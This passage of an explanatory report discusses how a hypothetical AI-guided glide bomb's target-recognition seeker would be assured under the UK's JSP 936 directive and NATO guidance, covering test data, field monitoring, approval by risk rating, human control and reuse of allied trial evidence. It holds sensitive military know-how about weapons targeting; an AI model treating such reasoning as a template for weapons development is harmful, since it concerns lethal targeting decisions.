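Completeness and balance can conflict. A complete set reflects the real mix of vehicles, so it might contain very few combine harvesters, while a balanced set might include many more so that the network learns to recognise them. The team can balance the training set, then weight the verification results to match the mix expected in the field.

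When a team splits one collection into three sets, the ministry recommends checking that each set has the same characteristics as the original collection. A random split would usually pass this check, but such a split can hide poor performance on new scenes, as the ATRNet-STAR experiments showed. The ministry also recommends that, "where possible", teams collect verification data independently and include cases at and beyond the edge of the operating domain. This is clearly possible for civilian trucks, so a weapons authority should insist on it.

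Verification must cover the whole operating domain, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases. After retraining, testers must check both old and new behaviours. The ministry also recommends showing that the tests were sufficient, for example by measuring how much of the operating domain and of the model's internal structure they covered. Researchers have found little link between structural coverage and fault detection, so the authority should give domain coverage much more weight.

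### Monitoring a weapon that destroys itself

JSP 936 requires users to monitor the operating environment and the AI's performance at an appropriate rate. If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until the responsible officials review it. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a model that tested well can fail six months into service as conditions change. It also says that the monitoring requirement does not yet translate into concrete contract terms.

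Each glide bomb flies only once, so the air force would have to monitor the whole stock. It could, for instance, fly one seeker over 299 different civilian trucks every month. If the misidentification rate had risen to 2%, the seeker would almost certainly misidentify at least one truck. If the rate had risen only from 0.1% to 0.5%, the seeker would make no errors in 22% of flights. Even a seeker that still met a 0.1% rate would make at least one error in about a quarter of flights, so after a single error the air force should run more trials before withdrawing the weapon.

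### Who approves the weapon

The ministry assigns approval according to an ethical risk rating, which combines the impact and likelihood of harm:

| Risk rating | Approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second permanent under secretary, or ministers by exception |
| Major | A defence-level body, such as its requirements or investment committee |
| Moderate or minor | The service or organisation responsible, which may delegate the decision |

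AI in weapons receives special attention, but the level of approval still depends on the risk rating. The rating is based on residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. The glide bomb's team could therefore lower the rating by assuming that the unfamiliar-image check blocks most errors. The decision would then go to less senior officials, who would have to judge whether the check works. A better practice would be to count a safeguard only after the team has tested it.

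Outsiders cannot easily see how officials assign the ratings. *Supporting Resources*, which accompanies a tool developed with Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory, lists the directive's risk assessment toolkit as unavailable to the public.

The ministry also requires "meaningful human control", with human involvement suited to the context. A programme must set out where people exercise this control and who is accountable. With the glide bomb's data link switched off, the crew would still choose the search area, the time and the target type, but not the individual vehicle. The ministry does not publish a list of acceptable systems, because it holds that compliance depends on how a system carries out its task. The lack of a list allows judgement in unusual cases, but makes it hard for a developer to predict whether an authority would approve the bomb.

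### How the directive works in practice

By October 2025, 17 defence organisations had appointed Responsible AI Senior Officers. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) explains that these officers oversee governance and submit annual statements backed by auditable evidence. They do not develop, test or certify AI systems, so a satisfactory statement would not show that the glide bomb can distinguish a tank from a truck.

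The ministry describes its implementation as being at a "formative stage" and says it still has gaps in skills, data management and governance. More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The ministry also concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, but this is a self-assessment of management and contains no weapon test results.

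The Defence AI Centre's practitioner handbook offers more practical help. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes its templates for model cards, which are short records of a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations. System cards also describe the model's surroundings. For the glide bomb, a model card might record an error rate measured on a training computer, and a system card would add the bomb's processor and data link. The handbook presents assurance as a continuing cycle, but its legal and ethical content was still in development when Whittaker wrote.

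The same centre's AI Model Arena opened in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. The blogger amahmud describes it as a platform that evaluates suppliers' models for performance, reliability, robustness and security against JSP 936. It could help compare classifiers early on, but a seeker would still need trials with its own sensor and suitable confusers.

PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises a 2026 arXiv paper by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, *AI Assurance in UK Defence*. In a structured interpretive review, Cockburn and Farrow examined the requirements of the JSP 936 directive and grouped the practical problems they expected into eight areas, including the adequacy of evidence and argument, evidence management, human-AI interaction and ethics. They concluded that JSP 936 provides a foundation, but that using it well requires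 better methods, guidance and organisational skills.

Reviewing the text can identify requirements that are hard to meet, but it cannot show how often programmes fail to meet them. Still, the first difficulty matches a problem in the glide bomb's safety case, where nobody has defined how much evidence is enough.

The policy may change. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) record that its AI ethics panel discussed an update in December 2025, and the directive calls for a review at least every two years.

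### What NATO provides

NATO has six principles for responsible military use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They commit allies to broad aims but give no test method or error limit.

NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board is meant to help put the principles into practice. In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence reported that the board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI and advice on risk management. Certification to a general standard could show that a developer had followed good practice, but a seeker would also need its own limit on misidentification.

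NATO's munitions publications are more directly relevant. AOP-52 covers the safety of munition software, and AOP-15 covers assessing whether munitions are safe and suitable for service. Both are guidance for national authorities, so neither replaces a country's own decision to approve a weapon. A programme should check the current editions before assuming that they cover machine-learned target recognition.

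JAPCC, a NATO-accredited air power centre in Germany, offers its AI handbook as a "practical resource" for military leaders. The handbook is advisory and does not certify anything. No public NATO document appears to set a pass mark for a neural classifier that chooses a munition's target.

### Accepting an ally's evidence

Britain could avoid much testing by accepting American evidence for the glide bomb. The UK government's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* describes assurance as a logical argument built on evidence, often from different parties, so a British safety case could include evidence from American trials.

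Britain and the United States would first have to agree on terms. Under JSP 936, developers use "test data" to decide when training is complete, which is close to what the Pentagon calls validation. A separate team uses "verification data", which are closer to the Pentagon's independent test set. An American official who read that a British seeker scored 99% on "test data" could easily mistake a development result for an independent one.

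Next, Britain would have to compare the vehicles. Suppose American testers have covered the types that make up 90% of the trucks in the area where Britain wants to use the bomb. The overall misidentification rate is then:

overall rate = 0.9 × rate on covered types + 0.1 × rate on other types

To keep the total error rate below 0.1%, Britain could set a limit of 0.05% for the covered types and 0.55% for the others. With 97.5% confidence in each limit, it would have at least 95% confidence in both. That requires 7,376 error-free American trials and 669 British ones. Retesting everything would take 2,995 British trials.

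The saving depends on the American trials fairly representing how the covered trucks will appear to the seeker. If the Americans tested on dry ground and Britain plans to use the bomb in rain, the 7,376 trials support much less of the argument. The saving also depends on the British survey's 90% figure being correct.

Secrecy is another obstacle. The British directive requires a model trained on classified data to be classified at least as highly as those data. The United States might therefore sell Britain the bomb but refuse to share its tank images or the network's weights. Rule-based seekers also depend on secrecy, because an enemy who learned their thresholds could design better camouflage. But a British reviewer with access to the rules could check them without the original images.

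One solution is a joint test on sealed equipment. British testers would carry the American seeker over their own trucks and keep the list of vehicle types secret until the test ended. The Americans would keep control of the network, and both sides would witness the results. This could establish an error rate without exposing the weights, but if the seeker misclassified a horsebox as a tank, British engineers would need American help to find the cause.

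British policy is stricter about AI that Britain receives than about AI it shares. For foreign AI, the responsible officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy and obtain a statement of ethical assurance. For British AI going to a partner, the officer only "should" check, as far as possible, that its use would follow that policy. The ministry also advises programmes to consider whether foreign export controls would prevent Britain from maintaining or modifying a system. A contract for the glide bomb would need to settle access to the data, model and tests before Britain depended on the weapon.

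If Britain later retrained the network on its own trucks, the American trials would no longer establish an error rate for the British version, although the two countries could still share evidence on the fuze, wings and navigation.
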